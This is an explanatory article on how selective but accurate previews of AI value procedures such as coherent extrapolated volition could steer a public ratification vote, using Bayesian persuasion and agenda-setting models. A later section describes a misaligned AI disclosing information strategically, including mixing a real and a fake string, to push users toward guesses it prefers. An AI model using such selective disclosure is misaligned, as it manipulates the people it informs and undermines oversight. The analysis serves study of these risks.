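# Selective previews of AI value procedures and their power over a ratification vote

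## What is a preview of a value procedure, and who would control it?

A value-idealization procedure takes people's present values and works out what they would value if they knew more and could reflect better. Some writers on artificial intelligence want a very advanced AI to act on the output of such a procedure rather than on goals its builders wrote down. They worry that the builders may be wrong about what is good, and that an AI powerful enough to shape the long-term future would perpetuate the mistake.

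The public might reasonably want a say before anyone switches such a system on. In a ratification vote, people accept or reject a procedure, or choose one from a list, before an AI acts on its output. Nobody can tell from the specification what a procedure will conclude, just as nobody can tell a trial's verdict from the rules of evidence, so voters might ask to see previews first. A preview is a published report of all or part of what a simulation predicts a procedure would conclude.

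Someone, here called the publisher, has to decide which simulations to run and which reports to release. The publisher could influence the result considerably without publishing anything false. It is hard to say how much, because no vote of this kind has taken place. Estimates have to rest on economic theory and on evidence from experiments and ordinary referendums, and applying any of those results to a vote on an AI's values requires an inference.

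### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but frustrate what Yudkowsky called Fred's volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there.

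CEV does the same for everyone alive, and adds far more than one fact. It is what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had developed further together. The AI would model individual minds in whatever detail the task needs, estimate how these improvements would change them, and act where the resulting wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives an example of this. Nearly everyone's extrapolated self would object to an AI that turns people into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but extrapolated selves would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with those.

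In CEV, agreement is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky suggested that a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He also set a higher bar for steering the world towards a particular future than for ruling one out. The AI should discount a wish when the extrapolation is unpredictable ("spread"), when the wish contradicts itself ("muddle"), or when the present-day person would struggle to understand it ("distance"). Later in the essay, he doubted whether these rules belonged in the starting version. He meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first process that could rewrite or replace itself once it had worked out what people would want instead.

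### Why several procedures could be on offer

Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that CEV has different versions depending on how its free parameters are set. The most obvious parameter is whose volitions count. Answering "everybody" leaves open whether to include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, the unborn, animals and digital minds. A commenter on the Arbital article listed rival weightings that someone could defend in good faith, such as equal weight for each living person, weight in proportion to present influence, or weight for everyone who has ever lived. The designers must also decide how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, and what sort of society the extrapolated people are supposed to have grown up in.

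These settings can greatly change the output, for example on the treatment of animals. Bostrom feared that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous bloc could stop it from protecting animals. Arbital describes a "parliamentary" rule with roughly the opposite effect. Each extrapolated person has limited influence and can use most of it on the question that matters most to them, so a small group with strong feelings about animals should prevail over a majority that barely cares.

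The parliamentary rule also has a setting for what happens if bargaining fails, which looks like a technicality. Bostrom's original version let a randomly chosen member dictate the outcome. Thomas Cederborg saw the danger in this, and Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For simplicity, suppose also that any of the other 99% would use a dictatorship to give everybody heaven, worth 1 unit to each person. An ordinary member then expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from a breakdown. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would give up nearly the whole future to avoid it. A voter who read plain descriptions of two versions of CEV, one with this fallback and one without, would be unlikely to notice the difference.

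Some alternatives drop CEV altogether. Bostrom considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. If the answer turned out to be "maximize pleasure", the AI might convert all the matter within reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and humans would probably not survive. He also considered having the AI follow CEV, but only among morally permissible actions.

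The stakes of a ratification vote, and of controlling the previews, depend on how much the candidates' outputs differ. The baseline example suggests that they can differ enormously. If they converge, neither the vote nor control of the previews matters much. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting points might all lead to essentially the same end, or might settle into different ends, each best by its own standard, and he did not claim to know which. He and Bostrom both hoped for convergence. Even a single procedure may have more than one possible output. Yudkowsky expected that different possible futures of the same Fred, given the same education, would probably write different AIs.

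### Looking before running

When Yudkowsky proposed CEV, he asked whether the programmers should look at the extrapolated outcome before setting the AI irrevocably in motion. He was uneasy about this, partly because he thought even a good future would contain something to horrify people today. He considered a "Last Judge", one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 for go or 0 for stop. He left open whether a safe design would need such a judge.

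The judge gets only a single bit, to approve or reject, so that they can't shape the proposal themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", but he noticed that an off switch becomes a steering wheel when used repeatedly. Anyone who may reject a proposal and ask for another is in effect choosing from a list, and a free choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits of influence. He would allow three tries, which come to about 1.6 bits, but not sixteen, which come to 4 bits. He used the term gerrymandering for flipping through acceptable solutions until one suits you especially well.

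Arbital describes a trade-off between debugging and moral hazard, using the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a CEV system and previewed its outcome, they might have been appalled by a future without glorious deaths in combat and overridden it. But refusing to look on principle could have meant discovering too late that a fault was making the system turn the world into paperclips. The proposed compromise is again a lone reviewer who gives a one-bit answer, this time perhaps in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing about what the reviewer saw.

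Bostrom described how a preview could work. Before launching an AI that would carry out humanity's CEV, the project would build a separate "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what the first AI would do. The oracle could supply pictures of the future, figures for how many sentient beings would exist at different dates, and their average, highest and lowest well-being. It could also provide biographies of a few randomly selected individuals and point out features that the operator had not thought to ask about. If the forecast showed a ruined world, the project could scrap the code and try again.

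The drawbacks Bostrom listed are less obvious. CEV is supposed to keep the peace because people who disagree deeply can each expect it to favor their views. In his example, a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept CEV because each believes that better-informed people would come to agree with them. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let an experiment settle it, and adds that such agreement is easier before the answer is known. A preview reveals the answer, so it could make agreement harder. It could also deter a sponsor who was willing to do the right thing only while it was unclear what they would have to give up. And people who can reject every draft may end up with a future shaped by their present preferences. Bostrom still favored allowing a preview, but he would limit the reviewer to a simple veto that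 could be used only a few times before the whole project is called off.

Some readers of the book found this balance odd. They replied that if there is a real chance the AI will destroy the world, nobody should give up an effective check to keep sponsors from finding out that the plan is not quite what they wanted. Those who value that ignorance for the sake of peace could restore some of it by deliberately adding randomness to the plan. A more damaging reply is that the preview might not work at all. If the danger is that human values are too subtle for the builders to have conveyed properly, an AI that has missed the subtleties is poorly placed to point out the parts of the future where they are missing. It would have to be ignorant of some details of what people care about and yet know where that ignorance affects the plan, so previews would help only within a fairly narrow range of ability.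 Close review also takes a lot of human attention for each AI, which is easier to imagine in a brief period before launch than in a world with trillions of AIs.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom described a public vote, though Yudkowsky did describe a vote of the programming team on whether to shut the AI down. Moving from one reviewer to an electorate matters because the precautions above restrict what the reviewer can send back but do very little about what the reviewer sees. Bostrom's operator could explore the forecast and ask follow-up questions, while most voters would see only a few pictures, statistics and biographies that somebody had picked out. Bostrom's description depends heavily on the phrase "randomly selected", and in a public campaign somebody would have to make sure that the selection was random.

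### Control of the ballot

Political economists have for decades studied a related kind of influence called agenda-setting power, which is influence over a collective decision that comes from controlling what is put before voters rather than from voting. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled it with an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget. This official, whom they call the setter, makes one proposal. If a majority rejects it, spending reverts to a level already fixed by law.

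Suppose five voters have ideal spending levels of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from their ideal. The fallback is 20. In an open contest of proposals, the median voter's ideal of 50 would beat any alternative. A setter who wants high spending can get much more than 50. The median voter is 30 points from both the fallback and a proposal of 80, so 80 is just acceptable (Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes). The voters at 60 and 70 prefer 80 to 20, so 80 passes with three votes out of five. At 81, the median voter would vote no and the proposal would fail.

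The most the setter can get depends on the fallback. It is 60 when the fallback is 40, and 100 when the fallback is 0. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a harsh fallback helps the setter. In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. They also warned that the decisive voter need not be the median one. The calculation above assumes that voters mind a shortfall and an excess equally.

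In a ratification vote, the fallback is whatever voters expect to happen if they say no. They might expect a delay and a better proposal, or they might expect a less careful developer to launch first, in which case they would accept almost anything. Allowing several rounds of voting doesn't necessarily solve this. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes repeated proposals, each tailored to the default left by the previous vote. The voters are sophisticated, and the setter cannot commit to future proposals. She still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting default, provided that preferences meet a condition that holds when policies can vary in enough ways.

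### Control of what voters believe

Everyone in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows what is on the ballot. The setter can get no more than 80 because the median voter would recognize a proposal of 81 and reject it. Lupia (1992) instead studied referendum voters who are unsure what a proposal would do. He gave conditions under which, if a single setter controls the agenda and voters are at all uncertain, voters can choose only between the status quo and the setter's favorite policy. Both options may be far from what the median voter wants.

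Uncertainty of that kind would be extreme in a vote on a value-idealization procedure, and it lets someone influence the result without controlling the ballot. Suppose the scale now measures how much of the world's resources an AI would put to shared purposes rather than leave to individuals. The ballot names one procedure, which the publisher had no part in choosing. A median voter who is sure the procedure would land at 90 rejects it in favour of the fallback at 20, but accepts it if sure it would land at 70. A publisher who can shift that voter's belief from 90 to 70 can therefore change the result.

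This influence is also harder to see. When a setter keeps the popular option off the ballot, anyone can see that 50 is missing, but a preview that the publisher never released leaves no visible gap. A journalist who checks the published previews will find that each is accurate, since true statements are enough to move a voter who reasons well. To find the influence, the journalist would need to know what else the publisher ran. The publisher can also release accurate previews of how badly things might go if the vote fails. This works like the example of the old bridge, except that the publisher only has to change what people believe about the bridge's condition.

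### Public input as it stands in 2026

Ordinary people already have some say in the written principles that AI developers use in training. A "constitution" is a list of such principles in plain language, such as an instruction to respect human autonomy. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed principles and then voted on a subset. OpenAI has gathered public input on its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Other researchers have called for the public to ratify candidate constitutions, or proposed participatory "living constitutions" that stay open to revision.

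The choice of candidate principles also affects what people get to judge. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, observed that deliberation and voting both need a supply of candidate principles, and that millions of people cannot each propose one for debate. Their method uses a language model to rewrite people's stated values, and their reasons for preferring one AI response to another, as general principles. It then groups similar principles, summarizes each group and keeps the highest scorers. People who compared the resulting constitution with one inferred from preferences alone liked it better. The method involves many small decisions about what to keep. For example, in the survey of general values, the researchers set the number of groups on the assumption that each should represent at least three contributions, so an opinion that only one person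 holds may never get its own group. The researchers describe these steps openly, and there is nothing sinister in them, but whoever makes these decisions shapes the list before anyone compares constitutions.

A great advantage of a constitution over CEV is that voters can read it and find any principle they dislike. People can't see the conclusions of a value-idealization procedure like CEV until someone runs it or a simulation of it. As of December 2026, nobody has put such a procedure to a vote.

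### The parts of the model

A ratification vote with previews can be stripped down to a publisher, some voters, a procedure, the previews and the vote. Events happen in this order:

1. Somebody other than the publisher settles the procedure, the wording of the ballot and the voting rule.
2. The publisher orders runs. A run is one execution of a simulation of the procedure, with particular settings and random choices.
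3. The publisher releases previews, each of which reports a real run accurately. Releasing some genuine results and withholding others is selective disclosure. Full disclosure means publishing everything the simulations reveal about how each procedure would turn out.
4. Voters begin with a prior, meaning the probabilities they give to the possible outcomes before they see any previews. Afterwards they hold a posterior, the probabilities as revised.
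5. The procedure passes if at least *k* voters approve it, which is called a *k*-voting rule. For a simple majority of five, *k* is 3.

Suppose the five voters from the budget example, with ideals of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, are voting on a procedure that would land at either 60 or 90, and nobody is sure which. The fallback is still 20. The voters at 60 and 70 prefer both possibilities to the fallback and will approve whatever the preview says. The voter at 30 prefers the fallback to both. The voter at 40 is indifferent between 60 and the fallback, and so could approve only if certain of 60.

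That leaves the voter at 50, who is 30 points from the fallback, 10 points from an outcome of 60 and 40 points from an outcome of 90. If *q* is this voter's probability for 90, the expected distance is 10 + 30*q*, and approval is worthwhile if that is at most 30. The procedure therefore passes when *q* is two-thirds or less. If the prior is 0.8, it fails. A publisher who wants it to pass has to lower this voter's probability from 0.8 to two-thirds using only true reports.

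## How can true previews move a rational voter in a chosen direction?

A thorough simulation would probably not win over the voter at 50, because four times out of five it would confirm the voter's fear of an outcome at 90. A less thorough simulation might succeed. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much someone can influence an audience by choosing what kind of evidence to produce, even when the audience knows how and why it was chosen. Bayesian persuasion is now the name for the study of how a sender who designs an experiment can influence a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule. An experiment here is a rule that sets the probability of each possible preview in each possible state of the facts.

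### The prosecutor's test

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" has a prosecutor and a judge, who both put the probability that a defendant is guilty at 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but must by law report all the results honestly.

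The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation settles the question. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a flawed test that is always positive for guilty defendants and positive 3/7 of the time for innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test positive, but so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A positive result therefore means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people despite knowing that only about 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions.

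A ratification vote with a single voter has the same structure. Suppose a procedure is good with probability 0.3, where "good" means that the voter would prefer it to the fallback, and the voter approves if that probability is at least 0.5. The publisher, who wants approval, can use an experiment that always gives a favourable result when the procedure is good and gives one 3/7 of the time when it is bad. The voter then approves with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. This applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's result to value procedures, which they did not write about, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the two states are.

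The voter gains nothing from the preview. A voter who sees no preview rejects the procedure and is right 70% of the time. With the publisher's preview, the voter rejects 40 procedures in every 100, all of them bad, and approves 30 good ones and 30 bad ones, so 70 decisions are still correct. Under full disclosure the voter would be right every time, at least about what the simulations can reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run, and even the best available simulation of a procedure might be wrong about it.

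### An honest experiment with a 3/7 error rate

Ordinary decisions about scope can produce a preview that looks good for 3/7 of bad procedures, even if the simulator isn't rigged. Suppose the voter cares about seven topics, such as punishment, family life and the treatment of animals. A good procedure reaches acceptable conclusions on all seven, while a bad one goes wrong on four, and nobody knows in advance which four. The publisher promises to pick one topic at random, simulate the procedure's conclusions on it, and publish them in full. A good procedure always passes, and a bad one passes 3/7 of the time.

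The publisher could have promised to preview more topics. In this invented case, each extra topic makes the voter's decision better and the publisher's prospects worse:

| Topics previewed | Chance of approval | Chance that the voter decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% |
| 3 | 32% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 30% | 100% |

A publisher that wants approval will stop after previewing one topic. It could give respectable reasons, such as the cost of simulation or the public's limited attention.

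### Beliefs have to average out

The voter's posteriors must average to the prior, which limits the publisher. In the example, the voter's probability that the procedure is good goes to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible. The rule holds because a voter who expected the preview to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident before seeing it. So a publisher who wants some previews to raise the voter's confidence has to accept that others will lower it.

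Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that rational updating imposes no other restriction. Some experiment can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. In that experiment, the probability of showing a preview in a given state is the state's posterior probability after that preview, multiplied by the preview's overall frequency and divided by the state's prior probability. For a favourable preview of a bad procedure, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

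The averaging rule also gives a general ceiling. Let *p* be the prior probability that the procedure is good, *t* the voter's threshold for approval, and *a* the probability of approval. Whenever the voter approves, the posterior is at least *t*, and otherwise it is at least 0. The average posterior is therefore at least *a* × *t*. Since the average has to equal *p*,

*a* ≤ *p* / *t*.

If *p* is below *t*, the publisher can reach this ceiling with an experiment that always gives a favourable result when the procedure is good, and gives one with probability *p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)] when it is bad. This assumes that an indifferent voter approves. If indifferent voters reject, the publisher must make favourable previews slightly stronger evidence, and can get as close to the ceiling as it likes without reaching it.

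For the voter at 50, a "good" outcome is 60, which has a prior of 0.2, and the threshold is one-third. The publisher can win with probability 0.2 / (1/3) = 0.6 by using previews that look favourable half the time when the outcome would be 90. This voter's expected distance from the result is then 30 points, the same as under the fallback, whereas full disclosure would have reduced it to 26.

Caution protects a voter by limiting how often the publisher can win approval. A voter who thinks approving a bad procedure is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one should approve only if the probability that the procedure is good is at least 0.9. If the voter's prior is 0.3, the publisher can win approval at most a third of the time. The publisher could try to lower the threshold with previews that make the fallback look bad, but the voter's beliefs about the fallback must also average to their prior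 across the possible previews.

A selective preview does not leave the voter worse off, on average, than no preview, because a person who decides alone, knows how the evidence came about and updates correctly can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion in the real world systematically harms its audience, that may be a sign that the audience is not fully rational. A rational voter still loses the information that a different experiment would have supplied, which in the example would have raised the voter's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

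### Reading the publisher's power off a graph

When the publisher's aims are more complicated than winning one yes-or-no vote, the simple ceiling no longer applies, but a graphical method does. It plots the publisher's payoff, v̂(μ), against μ, the voter's probability that the procedure is good. For a publisher who cares only about approval, v̂ is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so the graph is a single step.

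An experiment with two possible previews gives two points on the graph, one for each posterior. The height of the straight line between them, measured at the prior, is the publisher's expected payoff, because the prior is a weighted average of the two posteriors and the expected payoff is the average of the two heights with the same weights. Without a preview, the publisher's payoff is the height of the step at 0.3, which is 0. The best available line runs from the point where belief and payoff are both 0 to the edge of the step, where belief is 0.5 and payoff is 1. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

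Doing this for every prior traces out the concave closure of v̂, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below v̂. (A concave curve is one that lies on or above any straight line joining two of its points.) In symbols, with μ₀ for the prior,

V(μ₀) = max E[v̂(μ)], over all distributions of posteriors with E[μ] = μ₀.

In the example, V(μ) equals 2μ for μ up to 0.5 and 1 above that. The publisher's gain from persuasion is the gap between the curves at the prior, V(μ₀) − v̂(μ₀). In the review *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in 1966, before the field existed, for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The worry was that American conduct in arms talks might reveal the contents of the American arsenal to the Russians.

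The graph also shows when the publisher gains nothing from a preview. If the prior is already 0.5 or higher, the voter approves by default and a preview can only reduce the chance of approval, so the publisher would not release one. If the voter is certain that the procedure is bad, no experiment can change that belief. And if v̂ is concave everywhere, the two curves coincide and the publisher does best by revealing nothing.

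In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician can choose any policy on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants to match the facts, while the lobbyist's preferred policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed bias. The lobbyist does best by funding a fully revealing study if the facts carry more than half the weight in that preference, and no study if they carry less. A misleadingly partial study is never the unique best choice. In a ratification vote, by contrast, much of the publisher's power comes from the yes-or-no ballot, because a small change of belief can reverse a voter's decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that when the receiver has a finite number of options, the sender gains at almost every prior, as long as there is some finding it would want to share.

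In the example, the publisher's best experiment produces unfavourable previews that make the voter certain the procedure is bad, and favourable ones that only just persuade them to approve it. Both features hold more widely. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car dealer who frankly tells some customers that a model is not for them, which makes the rest more willing to buy. Even a publisher set on winning approval would release some devastating previews, so releasing one does not prove that a publisher is neutral.

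But a voter who approves at exactly 0.5 will change their mind on the slightest further bad news, so a publisher has to worry about what voters might find out for themselves. Kamenica's review describes work by Ludmila Matyskova showing that the possibility of such independent research can never help the sender and can hurt it.

Uncertainty about the voter's threshold also pushes the publisher toward stronger evidence. Suppose the publisher thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6. Previews aimed at 0.5 look favourable 60% of the time, but a favourable preview persuades the voter only half the time, so the chance of approval is 30%. Previews aimed at 0.6 look favourable 50% of the time and always persuade when they do, so the chance is 50%. The publisher would aim at 0.6, and a voter whose threshold is really 0.5 would get more information than they needed.

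### What the publisher has to promise

All of these numbers depend on commitment, the publisher's binding promise, made before results are known, about what it will run and show. In Kamenica's account, the sender chooses an experiment, and the receiver sees which one. Chance then determines the facts and the result, and the receiver sees the result and acts. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate the promise into three parts: the receiver knows what information the sender is gathering, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot fabricate any.

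For a simulator, this would mean announcing in advance the version of the procedure, the settings, the topics, the number of runs, the source of the random choices and the form of the published summary. Outsiders would also have to be able to check that the publisher did what was announced. In the seven-topic example, the lottery has to be held in public after the announcement. A publisher who draws topics in private until one comes out well is running a different experiment, and a voter who treats it as the announced one will be misled.

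Courts and medicine already have rough equivalents of a rule against selective previews. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Major biomedical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A simulation is harder to police than a trial, because the publisher of a preview can rerun it without recruiting patients and might leave no trace outside its own computers.

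The promise matters because a voter discounts anything the publisher would have said regardless. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compared what the same prosecutor achieves under different rules. If the prosecutor can only make unverifiable assertions, the judge ignores them and never convicts. If the prosecutor can commit, but only to tests without any random element, the best choice is to reveal everything, which produces convictions 30% of the time. Full commitment produces them 60% of the time. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, studied unverifiable talk by a sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts. They showed that the quasiconcave envelope, a curve that may keep jumps the concave closure would smooth over, then replaces the concave closure. For the single step, this envelope is the step itself,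 so talk gains the sender nothing at a prior of 0.3.

The publisher would therefore want commitment. Registration and audits restrain whoever produces the evidence, but they also make a publisher's favourable previews believable. So a publisher could sincerely campaign for strict auditing of its one-topic preview.

A report's power to persuade depends on its credibility. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) studied a sender who announces a reporting plan that an institution follows only with some probability. Otherwise, the sender secretly dictates the report. In their example, a government wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy. With a fully independent bank, average investment is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the bank is independent two-thirds of the time, the government does best to order a fully revealing report, and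 investment averages 1.33. At any lower level of independence, average investment drops to 1, the amount the firm would invest with no report.

If we apply their model to the single voter, a publisher who can dictate the preview will always make it favourable, so the official plan has to give fewer bad procedures a favourable preview to compensate. The publisher can keep its 60% chance of approval as long as the voter thinks there is at least a 4/7 (about 57%) chance that the preview is genuine. At exactly 4/7, the official plan must reveal everything. Below that, no favourable preview can persuade the voter, and the chance of approval falls to zero. Moderate distrust would therefore neither reduce the publisher's chance of approval nor improve the voter's accuracy, which stays at 70% throughout.

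Some publishers could move voters without committing in advance to what they will reveal. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, considered a sender who already knows the facts and can make any provably true statement, however vague. In the prosecutor's case, this sender does worse than one who can commit, because the best test needs a random element and a provable statement about guilt has none. The paper showed that the sender can do as well as with commitment when the receiver has two options and the possible states form a continuum.

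Suppose a procedure's quality could be anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the voter wants it if the score is above 70. A publisher who knows the score proves that it is at least 40 whenever that is true. This happens 60% of the time, and in half of those cases the score is above 70, so the voter approves. If the score is below 40, the publisher can't truthfully make the claim, and the voter takes anything vaguer as a bad sign. The broad claim "at least 40" serves the same purpose here as the random test. The conclusions of a real value procedure would vary in far more ways than good and bad, so this version is probably more realistic than the two-state one.

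Other weakened promises also leave the publisher's power intact. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender whose audience sees only the overall distribution of messages, not how they were produced. The sender can change the test as long as that distribution stays the same. A publisher who only wants approvals gains nothing from such a change, because the number of approvals depends on how often each message is sent, which stays the same. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) found an equilibrium that still delivers the full 60% even when the prosecutor can secretly run extra tests and hide the results.

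Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the receiver could commit to the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remained, the sender would have to disclose everything. A voter who could credibly promise to reject any procedure that previews left uncertain would therefore get full disclosure from a publisher able to provide it. But the promise is hard to keep, because a voter with a threshold of 0.5 would want to approve a procedure that is 90% likely to be good.

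### A ballot with two procedures

The same reasoning applies to a choice between two procedures. The figures below are an original calculation from the averaging rule, not a published finding. Suppose procedure A is good with probability 0.4 and procedure B with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Voters share these beliefs, pick whichever procedure is more likely to be good, and choose A in a tie. Without previews, B always wins.

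A publisher who prefers A can preview A alone and disclose nothing about B. A wins if its posterior reaches 0.5, so its chance of winning is at most 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The preview that achieves this is always favourable when A is good and favourable two-thirds of the time when A is bad. Without it, A would certainly lose. Voters get a good procedure 50% of the time, because whichever one wins has an even chance of being good. If the publisher disclosed everything about both, voters would get a good procedure 70% of the time, missing out only when both were bad, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

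A comparison of the two can be even stronger. Suppose the publisher announces a test and reports only whether A "matches or beats" B on it. The publisher designs the test so that A passes two-thirds of the time when A is bad and B is good, and always passes otherwise. A then wins 90% of the time.

| What voters see | A wins | Voters get a good procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| The pro-A publisher's best preview of A alone | 80% | 50% |
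| The pro-A publisher's best comparison | 90% | 50% |
| Everything about A, nothing about B | 40% | 70% |
| Everything about both | 70% | 70% |

The last row overstates A's support, since A wins outright in only 20% of cases and gets the other 50% from ties. More surprisingly, the row above it shows that voters do just as well with full disclosure about A alone as with full disclosure about both, because they can choose A if it is good and otherwise fall back on B's even chance of being good. In this ballot, the preview does harm because it reveals so little about A, not because it is one-sided. A rule that only required equal numbers of previews for each procedure could leave this problem in place.

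A publisher who prefers B would release nothing and win every time. If the publisher favours A instead, A's chances rise from zero to 80% or 90%, even though the procedures and voters are the same and neither publisher says anything false.

### How much can the audience gain from a misaligned AI?

The publisher might be an AI, or rely on one to decide what to report. In the forum question *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help people learn from AI systems that are good at persuasion. Eric Neyman answered that it might be the wrong tool, since people choose an AI's rewards and could penalize it for withholding information. He thought the harder problem was getting the AI to be truthful, and the model already assumes truthfulness. Penalties for withholding would help voters only if someone on their side set the rewards.

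*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) uses the model to study how much useful information a person still gets when a misaligned AI discloses whatever suits it best. The state of the world is a string of *n* bits. The AI sees them all, while the user knows only the prior and the AI's disclosure rule. The user guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each guess of 1, right or wrong. A voter who judges a procedure feature by feature would be in a similar position if its publisher wanted every feature to look acceptable.

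If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing. The AI can treat each bit as a separate prosecutor's case, and a user who would have guessed a bit correctly 70% of the time still does so. Correlation between bits can help the user, because evidence that makes one bit look like a 1 may also reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos constructed a six-bit example in which a user relying on the prior gets 3.1 bits right on average. The AI's best disclosure leads the user to guess five 1s on average and raises the user's score to as much as 3.9, an improvement by a factor of about 1.26.

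They also proved that the factor can never exceed 3/2. If the user would get R₀ bits right from the prior alone, the AI's optimal disclosure raises the score to at most (*n* + R₀)/2, which is halfway between R₀ and a perfect score. The 3/2 limit follows because guessing the likelier value of each bit already gets at least half of them right. A user who would score 70 out of 100 unaided can therefore expect at most 85, even if the AI chooses whichever of its own optimal disclosure rules helps the user most.

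In the proof, the user's score and the AI's score cannot add up to more than *n* plus the expected number of 1s in the true string. So if the AI is guaranteed a high score, that limits how high the user's score can be.

Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can guarantee a high score with a simple trick. It draws a fake string at random from the prior and shows the user both the real and fake strings without saying which is which. The user knows that one is fake, but each is equally likely to be real. Any bit that is 1 in either string is therefore at least 50% likely to be 1, so the user is willing to guess 1. If a bit has prior probability *p* of being 1, the user guesses 1 with probability 2*p* − *p*². The AI's best rule must do at least as well as this trick, and substituting the trick's score into the first fact gives the halfway bound.

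The user can gain little when the bits are only weakly correlated. If every possible string is at least 95% as likely as it would be with independent bits, the gain is at most 5% of *n*, or five points when *n* is 100. The largest possible factor for strings in general is still unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

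## How far can previews steer a divided electorate?

A person who decides alone can protect themselves from a selective preview by ignoring it, but a voter who ignores it is still exposed to its effect on other people's votes. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) extended Kamenica and Gentzkow's model from one receiver to a group that votes, and found that accurate information can make every member worse off.

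### An accurate preview that hurts every voter

Their simplest example has three voters and a proposal that passes with two votes. To turn it into a ratification vote, suppose a procedure would devote a disputed share of the world's resources to wilderness, to religious communities or to space settlement. Nobody knows which, and all three are equally likely. Each voter cares about a different cause. The figures are payoffs from approval, measured against the fallback:

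| | Wilderness | Religion | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Voter B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Voter C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Without a preview, each voter expects a payoff of (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3, so all three vote no. Under full disclosure, they learn which cause wins, and the two losers vote the procedure down. Rejection seems right in both cases, since the payoffs total −0.9 whichever cause wins.

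Suppose the publisher promises to reveal one of the two causes that the procedure would not favour, chosen at random. If the preview rules out space, wilderness and religion are equally likely. A and B each expect (1.1 − 1)/2 = +0.05 and vote yes, while C is sure to lose and votes no. The procedure passes by two votes to one. The same happens if the preview rules out either of the other causes, so approval is certain. Before the preview, every voter therefore expects −0.3, compared with 0 under silence or full disclosure.

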